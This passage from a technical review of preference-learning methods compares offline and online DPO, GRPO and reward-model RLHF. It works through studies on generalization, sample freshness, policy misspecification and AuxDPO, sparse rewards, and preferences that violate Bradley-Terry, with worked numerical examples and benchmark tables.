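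Swamy and colleagues next asked whether reward models make better use of varied data, because the Reddit comparisons contain summaries from many different models. They tested this with a narrower dataset, in which the fine-tuned starting policy wrote all the summaries and GPT-4o labelled them. A round of online DPO still improved the offline DPO policy, but online DPO from the starting policy only matched offline DPO. They had expected this match, because the online version relabels similar summaries with a less accurate judge. The match also suggests that some of the gap in the main experiment came from replacing other models' summaries with the policy's own.

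Reward models generalized better than policies trained as reward models. They predicted held-out human choices more accurately and were better at picking the best of many new summaries. Swamy and colleagues point out that this still leaves the better generalization unexplained, because both kinds of model had the same starting point and the same data.

Their own explanation is that, for many tasks, judging a finished answer is simpler than writing one. In a maze, for example, a model can judge a route by checking that it reaches the exit without passing through a wall, but to produce a route it must know which way to turn at every point. If networks can learn simpler functions from fewer examples, a reward model needs fewer examples to learn to judge answers than a policy needs to learn to write them. Reinforcement learning then searches only among policies that are optimal for some simple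 reward, while offline training has to search among all policies.

A small example shows why the policy can be more complicated than the reward model. Suppose a response has two words, each "a" or "b". The reward is 2 for "a a", 0 for "a b", and 1 for both responses that start with "b". The average reward is 1 after either first word, but with β = 1 and a uniform reference policy, the optimal policy starts with "a" 61% of the time, because e² + e⁰ is about 8.4 and e¹ + e¹ is about 5.4. The probability of the first word depends on a sum of exponentiated rewards over all possible continuations. For a long response, the policy network has to approximate such a sum at every token, while the reward model scores the finished text once.

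If this account is right, online training should lose its advantage where writing a good response is no harder than judging one. Swamy and colleagues tested this by having the model write two-word summaries, and online DPO improved the win rate by about one point at most. They also replaced human preference with ROUGE-L, a measure of how many words a summary shares, in order, with a particular human-written one. Judging by this measure requires knowing the human-written summary, and anyone who knows it can copy it. Online DPO gave no improvement in this test.

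Both results fit the theory, but other explanations fit them too. Any method has less room to improve a two-word summary. With ROUGE-L, the reward model has no access to the human-written summary, so it may have been too inaccurate to help. Swamy and colleagues also found that a much smaller reward model picked summaries about as well as one the size of the policy. This suggests judging summaries is simple, although limited or noisy labels could also keep a larger reward model from doing better.

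*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* raises a stronger objection. It argues that a language model can learn to judge answers through its implicit reward without learning to write good ones. The model only has to raise the probability of a good answer relative to that of a bad one, and both can remain extremely unlikely. The offline policies of Tang and colleagues showed a similar pattern, judging stored pairs better than the online policies did but writing worse answers. According to this objection, explicit reward models generalize better because they rely less on exact wording, not because writing is difficult. In both accounts, the reward model learns something from the comparisons that the policy misses. Both concern networks with limited data, so neither contradicts the theorem.

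### How fresh the samples need to be

Online training takes a lot of computation if the policy must write new responses before every update. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied how often they updated the model that writes the responses. They started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which wrote all the responses for offline DPO before training began. In other runs, they updated the response-writing model every 100, 10 or 5 training steps, or at every step. They also tested group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning method that samples several responses to a prompt and raises the probability of those with above-average reward.

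In the mathematics experiments, a program checked the answers. The starting model solved 47.4% of Math500, a standard problem set, and offline DPO raised this to 53.7%. Refreshing the DPO samples every 100 steps raised it to 58.9%. Fully online DPO and GRPO both scored between 58% and 59%, so refreshing the samples more often did not raise the score further.

For ordinary user requests, an existing reward model with 8 billion parameters ranked the responses, and two versions of GPT-4 served as judges. The table gives the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 and the score on Arena-Hard.

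| Method | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4 | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4o | Arena-Hard, GPT-4 | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 27.3 | 21.3 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.2 | 38.3 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| DPO, refreshed every 10 steps | 81.6 | 59.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Online DPO | 83.1 | 60.1 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 75.2 | 55.0 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

Offline DPO scored well below the online methods under both judges. On Arena-Hard, it trailed online DPO by 23 points with GPT-4 as the judge and by 12 with GPT-4o. Whether online DPO or GRPO scored higher on that benchmark depended on the judge. Fresh samples thus mattered more here than the choice between DPO's loss and a policy-gradient method, which made too small a difference for one judge to settle which was better.

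This is probably the cleanest comparison for measuring the value of fresh samples, because the offline responses came from the same starting model and the same reward model ranked them. But that reward model already existed and was not trained on the same preference data as offline DPO. Each new response could therefore bring in outside information, which Swamy and colleagues' theorem excludes.

A later study found a smaller and less consistent advantage. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained Qwen 2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. With 1.5 billion parameters, a version of GRPO solved 58.0%, compared with 49.1% for DPO and 54.4% for fine-tuning on correct solutions. With 0.5 billion, it solved 32.5% and DPO 34.0%. On the harder MATH benchmark, the methods Li compared at 1.5 billion parameters differed by only about half a point. Two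 other versions of GRPO did worse than DPO on GSM8K at both sizes, one of them collapsing to 5% or less, so online training isn't reliably better without a suitable implementation. Li has no online results for the 3- and 7-billion-parameter models, which leaves open whether the advantage grows or shrinks with size. (*Programming by Backprop* (2025) also reports GRPO ahead of DPO, on an arithmetic task with Llama-3.1-8B.)

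Better offline losses might narrow the gap, as *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) suggests for its own alternative to DPO, but Li's results give limited grounds for optimism. Li tested 20 variants of DPO, training each five times at 1.5 billion parameters, and found none significantly better than the original after correcting for the number of tests.

*Apertus 1.5* (2026), an open recipe that includes a 70-billion-parameter model, compares offline DPO, a length-normalized version, and online DPO, as well as ways of combining offline and online training. Its developers varied the learning rate, β and batch size for each of the three methods, which reduces the risk that one scores higher only because it was better tuned. They used open models as judges in these trials and GPT models in the final evaluation, and warn that the two sets of scores aren't comparable.

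### Fresh samples with a wrong label

Fresh samples let training act on the responses the policy currently produces. In the earlier example, DPO on stored comparisons of A and B couldn't correct a policy that gave A, B and C probabilities of 0.07, 0.03 and 0.90, although C was the worst response. If two new responses are sampled from this policy, there is an 18% chance that one is C and the other is A or B. The implicit reward for C is 3.2 higher than for A, so a label in favour of A gives a loss of 3.24, and training quickly makes C less likely.

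The correction depends on how the fresh samples are labelled. If a reward model wrongly scores C above A and B, and the developer always marks the higher-scoring response as the winner, C wins every fresh comparison with A or B, and DPO keeps raising its probability. Correcting this requires new human judgements, either as labels for the fresh samples or as training data for the reward model.

Tang and colleagues' experiments show how such errors build up. Their smaller preference model became less accurate during an online run, as the policy moved away from the responses the model was trained on. The policy's win rate eventually fell too.

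Sometimes this may cancel the benefit altogether. *CroCo* (2026) compared offline and online DPO on Danish tasks with EuroLLM-9B, a multilingual model. Offline DPO raised the average score by about 0.6 and held it there, while online DPO stayed within 0.2 of the starting point and varied more. The paper attributes this to the external reward model. Online training kept optimizing against the reward model's biases, while offline training used the model only once, to label a fixed set of responses. If this explanation is right, fresh samples can't fix the problem. However, the difference is small, and the evidence comes from only one language and one model.

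## 2025 to 2026: what DPO estimates when no policy fits the preferences

The proofs that DPO and RLHF reach the same policy, including the theorem of Swamy and colleagues, assume that the reward model and the policy can express the same rewards. Real networks rarely meet this condition. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* cites a 2022 system with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and a 175-billion-parameter policy. Developers with limited computing power also often train only some of a policy's weights.

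If the policy class leaves out the optimal policy, DPO and reward-model reinforcement learning can produce different policies, even with unlimited comparisons, perfect training and preferences that follow Bradley-Terry exactly.

### A policy with one adjustable number

*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows this with three responses, A, B and C, whose true rewards are 2, 1 and 0. The reference policy gives each a probability of one third. The policy being trained has one parameter, t, and gives A, B and C probabilities proportional to e^t, e^−t and 1. Raising t increases A's probability relative to C's and decreases B's relative to C's by the same factor. No value of t makes both A and B more likely than C, so no policy in this class can express the true ranking.

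To match Bradley-Terry preferences for these rewards, the policy's implicit rewards would have to differ by 1 between A and B, 1 between B and C, and 2 between A and C, but the differences it can express are 2βt, −βt and βt. At least one has to be wrong. Gopalan and colleagues prove that DPO chooses the implicit reward r that minimizes

Σ over pairs of n × KL(p* ‖ p_r),

where n is the number of comparisons of the pair, p* is the true preference probability, and p_r is the probability that r predicts. Geometrically, this projects the true reward onto the set of rewards that the policy class can express. If that set contains the true reward, every term can be zero and the counts don't matter. Otherwise, DPO fits the frequently compared pairs at the expense of the others.

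The table shows the results for β = 1. The DPO rows match the values Gopalan and colleagues report, and the last row comes from maximizing the RLHF objective for the true reward within the same policy class.

| | t | Policy (A, B, C) | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0 | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | 1.00 |
| DPO, 10 comparisons of each pair | 0.43 | (0.48, 0.21, 0.31) | 1.17 |
| DPO, 50 comparisons of B with C, 5 of each other pair | −0.40 | (0.21, 0.47, 0.32) | 0.90 |
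| RLHF | 1.00 | (0.66, 0.09, 0.25) | 1.42 |

When most comparisons are between B and C, DPO lowers the loss mainly by making B more likely relative to C. Only a negative t does this, and it also makes A less likely. DPO then ranks B above A, although 73% of people prefer A. The expected reward also falls below that of the reference policy.

If people compare A with B and A with C equally often, the learned ranking of A and B reverses once they compare B with C about 3.6 times as often as either of those pairs. At exactly that ratio, DPO returns the reference policy. These calculations use the true preference probabilities, so label noise doesn't cause the reversal, and collecting more comparisons in the same proportions wouldn't change the result. A larger β brings the policy closer to the reference policy but doesn't change the sign of t.

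The example also satisfies global coverage, with a constant of only 3. Gopalan and colleagues conclude that global coverage isn't sufficient for DPO to find the optimal policy. This doesn't contradict the guarantee of Song and colleagues, which also assumes that the implicit reward has a small average error. In this example, the mean squared error under the reference policy is at least 0.5 for every policy in the class.

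### RLHF weighs the errors differently

A reward model with a separate score for each response would recover the rewards 2, 1 and 0 from either set of counts. In its second stage, RLHF then has to find the best policy in the restricted class. Setting the derivative of its objective to zero gives

t = Cov(r, s) / (β Var(s)),

where s is 1 for A, −1 for B and 0 for C, and the covariance and variance are over responses sampled from the policy itself. Apart from the factor β, this is the slope in a linear regression of the reward on s. RLHF therefore also looks for the closest reward that the policy can express, but it measures closeness by the squared error on the policy's own responses. Once B is rare, errors on B hardly matter.

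*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* shows more generally that, at any point in training, the gradient of the RLHF objective is proportional to the negative gradient of a squared-error loss. This loss compares true and implicit reward differences on pairs sampled from the current policy. DPO instead uses a logistic loss on the pairs in the dataset.

Online DPO comes closer to RLHF because it samples pairs from the current policy, which changes how often each pair occurs. In the example, if people label the fresh pairs, online DPO settles at t = 0.87 regardless of the original counts. The logistic loss gives less weight to pairs on which the policy is already confident. A sampling scheme called PILAF compensates by drawing those pairs more often, so that online DPO's gradient approximates that of RLHF.

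The approximation gets worse when rewards are large or the implicit reward fits badly, and a restricted policy class causes a bad fit. In an experiment with a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model, the researchers scaled the true reward by 0.4, 1 and 4. RLHF's advantage over online DPO became clear as the scale rose.

### A correction with auxiliary variables

Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, a modified loss designed to produce the RLHF policy without training a reward model. They start with a large β, which keeps the policy close to the reference policy, so the covariance and variance in the formula for t are nearly the same as under the reference policy. Any two rewards with the same covariance with s then lead to nearly the same RLHF policy, so finding that policy doesn't require distinguishing between them. In the example, adding the same amount to the rewards of A and B leaves the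 covariance unchanged.

AuxDPO adds an adjustable number δ(y) to the implicit reward of each response in the DPO loss, subject to the condition

E over y ~ π_ref of [δ(y) ∇log π_ref(y)] = 0.

Here ∇ is the gradient with respect to the policy's parameters. In the example, the condition requires A and B to have the same δ. If βt = 0.5 and δ is 1.5 for A and B and 0 for C, the adjusted rewards are exactly 2, 1 and 0. All three predictions are then correct, so the comparison counts no longer affect the solution. After training, only the policy is kept, with t = 0.5/β.

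In the tests of Gopalan and colleagues, AuxDPO reached t = 0.5 with both sets of counts, for an expected reward of 1.20. This beats DPO in both cases but is well short of the RLHF optimum at β = 1, where t is about 1.00, because β = 1 is too small for the approximation. AuxDPO puts A first but gives C a higher probability than B, as every policy in this class that favours A must. Gopalan and colleagues' statement that AuxDPO maintains the correct ordering is therefore right only about A.

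For language models, AuxDPO uses two auxiliary numbers per recorded pair, together written δ, which must satisfy one equation for each trainable parameter. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 340,000 pairs has billions of equations for 680,000 unknowns, so unless the gradients of different responses are linearly dependent, the only exact solution is δ = 0, which reduces AuxDPO to ordinary DPO. AuxDPO therefore replaces the exact condition with a penalty on each batch and adds a small term that keeps δ away from zero.

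By the same count, a network this large can probably match almost any rewards on the recorded responses, at least near the reference policy. Its restrictions would then affect how it generalizes to other responses, which the theory doesn't cover. The argument for AuxDPO is stronger when developers train only a small adapter, where they can also enforce the condition exactly.

Gopalan and colleagues report larger gains from AuxDPO than from DPO or IPO. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions with ten options each. The model answered 25.4% correctly before training, 27.1% after DPO, 31.7% after IPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. When they trained it on MMLU-Pro questions instead, it answered 46.6% of held-out questions correctly after DPO, 47.2% after IPO and 52.0% after AuxDPO.

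They also measured how often three models gave the preferred response in a pair the higher probability. With Qwen3-0.6B trained on UltraFeedback, DPO lowered this accuracy on the RewardBench 2 benchmark by 8% relative to the starting model, while AuxDPO raised it by 18%. IPO did better than AuxDPO in one comparison, with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on MMLU-Pro. In tests with 20 random seeds, AuxDPO's advantage over DPO was significant when only the last layer or a small adapter was trainable, as the theory predicts.

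None of the experiments included RLHF, so they don't show that AuxDPO reaches the RLHF policy in practice. AuxDPO also uses more memory than DPO. With the 8-billion-parameter model, it reserved about 81 GiB on most of the GPUs, compared with 26 GiB for DPO.

### When RLHF wins and when DPO wins

Restricting the reward model hurts RLHF in the same way that restricting the policy hurts DPO. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* analyzes every combination of these restrictions, assuming unlimited comparisons and exact optimization. It scores each policy by its true expected reward minus the KL penalty.

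| | Policy class contains the optimal policy | Policy class lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Reward class contains the true reward | Both are optimal | RLHF is at least as good |
| Reward class lacks it | DPO is at least as good | Either can be better |

The examples behind this table use the same one-parameter class, with different rewards. Suppose A and B have a reward of 1, C has 0, and β = 0.1. Without any restriction, the optimal policy chooses A and B about half the time each, for an objective value of 0.96. In the restricted class, raising t improves the fit on A against C but worsens it on B against C. By symmetry, DPO stays at the reference policy for every β, and its value is 0.67. RLHF with the true reward picks one of the two good responses and almost never produces C, for a value of 0.89. (When the reward is less than about three times β, RLHF stays at the reference policy too.)

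When the reward model is restricted instead and the policy can be anything, the best-fitting reward model gives all three responses the same score, so RLHF returns the reference policy, which has a value of 0.67. DPO finds the unrestricted optimum, which has a value of 0.96.

If the policy and reward classes are both restricted but can express the same rewards, RLHF and DPO agree again. Online DPO can then do better than either. With rewards of 24, 12 and 0, β = 1 and t limited to between −2 and 2, offline DPO and RLHF both stop at t = 0.76, where A has a probability of 0.59. Online DPO continues to t = 2, where A has a probability of 0.87, because B becomes rarer and so do the comparisons of B with C that were keeping t low.

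Online sampling doesn't always help, though. With rewards of 12, 12 and 0, online DPO ended at the same suboptimal policy as offline DPO, even with PILAF. In both examples, online DPO also uses information that standard RLHF doesn't have, because it gets true preference labels for its new responses while RLHF has to rely on its reward model.

When one restricted class is larger than the other, the paper shows by example that either method can win, though some of these results are accidental. In one example, the reward class contains a single function, which wrongly scores A above B. RLHF still beats DPO, by 0.73 to 0.67, because this error makes RLHF choose A more often and C less often. In another, a larger reward class makes RLHF worse than DPO, but only by about five millionths. The examples prove that no general ranking exists, but they give little indication of how large the difference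 would be in practice.

The team tested these predictions with GPT-2, using an existing harmlessness model as the true reward. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last layer block and output layer. Over three random seeds, when the policy was weak and the true reward was used, RLHF did better than online DPO. When the reward model was weak, online DPO did better, whether or not the policy was also weak.

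This is the predicted pattern, but it doesn't show that a fully trainable GPT-2 can express the optimal policy, or that a half-frozen one can't. If online DPO got its labels from the true reward, as the paper's definition implies, its advantage over RLHF with a weak reward model is also expected.

The paper cites the 2023 film-review experiment as further evidence that DPO can beat PPO when the reward model is weak. But in that experiment DPO also beat a version of PPO that had direct access to the true reward, so a weak reward model can't be the whole explanation.

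### A sparse reward can need fewer comparisons

Even if both classes contain the right answer, one method may need more data to find it. The same paper constructs a task in which a response consists of two tokens, a and b. A list of d features, ψ(a), describes the first token, and the reward is

r*(a, b) = β(w·ψ(a) + ψ₁(a, b)).

The weights w are sparse, meaning only k of the d weights are nonzero. With d = 1,000 and k = 10, for example, people care about ten properties of the first token and ignore the other 990. The second term is a single feature of the complete response.

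A reward model only has to learn the ten nonzero weights. As in the earlier example with two-word responses, the optimal policy must also allow for likely continuations when it chooses the first token. Its log-ratio for that token is, up to a constant,

w·ψ(a) + log(E over b ~ π_ref of [exp(ψ₁(a, b))]).

The added term depends on the reference policy's likely continuations of each first token, so it can involve all 1,000 features. In that case DPO has to estimate 1,000 weights. The two models have the same number of parameters, but the policy's target is no longer sparse.

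With n comparisons, the squared error in the reward differences on the recorded pairs is at most of order √(k log d/n) for the reward model, ignoring its dependence on the confidence level, and at least of order d/n for DPO. Both results assume that the weights for the second token are known. The reward-model bound also depends on a training method that favours sparse weights by penalizing the sum of their absolute values. Ordinary reward models aren't trained with this penalty, although neural-network training might favour simple solutions in other ways. In a simpler linear model that treats the response as a single choice, the two methods have the same target and need the same amount of data.

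The bounds establish an advantage for RLHF only when data is limited. With d = 1,000, k = 10 and constants ignored, the bounds at 2,000 comparisons are 0.19 for the reward model and 0.50 for DPO. At 100,000 comparisons, they are 0.026 and 0.010. DPO's bound becomes the smaller one at about 14,500 comparisons, or d²/(k log d). DPO may still have the larger error beyond that point, because the reward model's actual error may be far below its upper bound. The corresponding bound on the quality of the RLHF policy shrinks more slowly than the reward model's bound, with the fourth root of k log d/n.

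To test the prediction, the researchers trained GPT-2 on between 1,000 and 9,000 comparisons, in separate experiments on general quality and safety. As the number of comparisons fell, the explicit reward model did better than DPO's implicit reward. This result fits the theory, but it also fits the earlier explanation that implicit rewards depend too much on exact wording. Nobody knows whether the true reward in these datasets is sparse.

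### Preferences that no scalar reward fits

In all these examples, some reward function fits the preferences exactly. Wills and colleagues study what happens when none does. In the earlier example, the preference rates were 73% for A over B, 73% for B over C and 75% for A over C. The log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A are therefore 1.0, 1.0 and −1.1. They add up to 0.9, but they would add up to zero if a reward function fit the preferences exactly.

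Pooled preferences can fail to fit a Bradley-Terry model even when each person's choices follow one. Suppose A is correct and polite, B is polite but wrong, and C is rude and wrong. Half of the people give two points for correctness, and the other half give two points for politeness. Across both groups, people choose A over B 69% of the time, B over C 69% of the time and A over C 88% of the time. If a single Bradley-Terry model fit these choices, the log-odds for the first two comparisons would add up to the log-odds for the third, but their sum is about 0.4 too low.

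Wills and colleagues define the triangle-curl as the average square of such sums, for three responses drawn independently from the distribution that supplied the comparisons. It is zero exactly when the preferences follow Bradley-Terry. Suppose the three responses in the 73–73–75 example are equally common. Three independent draws include all three responses with probability 2/9, and the sum is zero whenever a response repeats. The triangle-curl is therefore 0.9² × 2/9, or 0.18.

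They then compare DPO with an ideal predictor that can assign any probability to any pair. If the scores are otherwise unrestricted, DPO's lowest population loss exceeds the ideal loss by at most the triangle-curl divided by 24. In the example, this limit is 0.0075 and the actual excess is 0.0059. If all the true and predicted probabilities lie between some δ and 1 − δ, the excess is also at least δ²/6 times the triangle-curl, or about 0.001 in the example with δ = 0.18. No network, however large, can remove this excess while it predicts preferences from score differences.

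The best fit can still rank responses correctly when the triangle-curl is nonzero, as it does for A, B and C in the example. A cycle is more damaging. If 73% of people prefer A to B, 73% prefer B to C, and 73% prefer C to A, and the pairs are equally common, the best-fitting scores are all equal.

### Which errors more data can reduce

Wills and colleagues also give a bound for finite data, which covers networks with scores limited to the range from −B to B. With probability at least 1 − α, the excess loss is at most

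c(LN)^(−4a/d) + I/24 + 8R_n + 2M√(log(2/α)/(2n)).

- The first term covers limited network capacity. L and N set the network's depth and width, d is now the number of input dimensions, a measures the smoothness of the ideal score and is at most 1, and c is a constant.
- I is the triangle-curl, which depends only on people's preferences and on which responses they compare.
- The last two terms cover estimation from n comparisons. R_n measures how easily the network class can fit random labels, and M = log(1 + e^(2B)).

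More comparisons reduce only the estimation terms. A larger network reduces the capacity term but usually increases R_n. The capacity term can fall very slowly as the network grows. With 100 input dimensions and a = 1, doubling both depth and width reduces it by only about 5%.

The bound separates the causes of error, but it is too loose to predict their size. With scores between −5 and 5, 100,000 comparisons and α = 0.05, the final term alone is 0.086. That is more than ten times the 0.0075 from the triangle-curl in the example, and the two would be equal only with about 13 million comparisons.

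A reward model in RLHF also predicts preferences from score differences, so it has the same structural error. If both classes are unrestricted and the optimum is finite, Proposition 4 of Azar and colleagues implies that the two methods reach the same imperfect policy. That policy depends on how often people compare each pair. In the cycle, suppose people compare A with B and B with C ten times as often as C with A. The best-fitting rewards rank A first and C last, about 0.74 apart at each step. If the frequent pairs are instead B with C and C with A, B ranks first and A last.

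RLHF can also have capacity and estimation errors, and their size depends on each network and how it generalizes. When the rewards are 2, 1 and 0, however, a reward model with separate scores has no structural or capacity error, and only DPO's result depends on the comparison counts.

It is hard to measure how far real preferences depart from Bradley-Terry, and Wills and colleagues leave an estimator of the triangle-curl to future work. Even with 100 labels on each of the three pairs in the 73–73–75 example, the sum of 0.9 would have a standard error of about 0.4. Many preference datasets have only one pair per prompt, so they contain no triangles to check.
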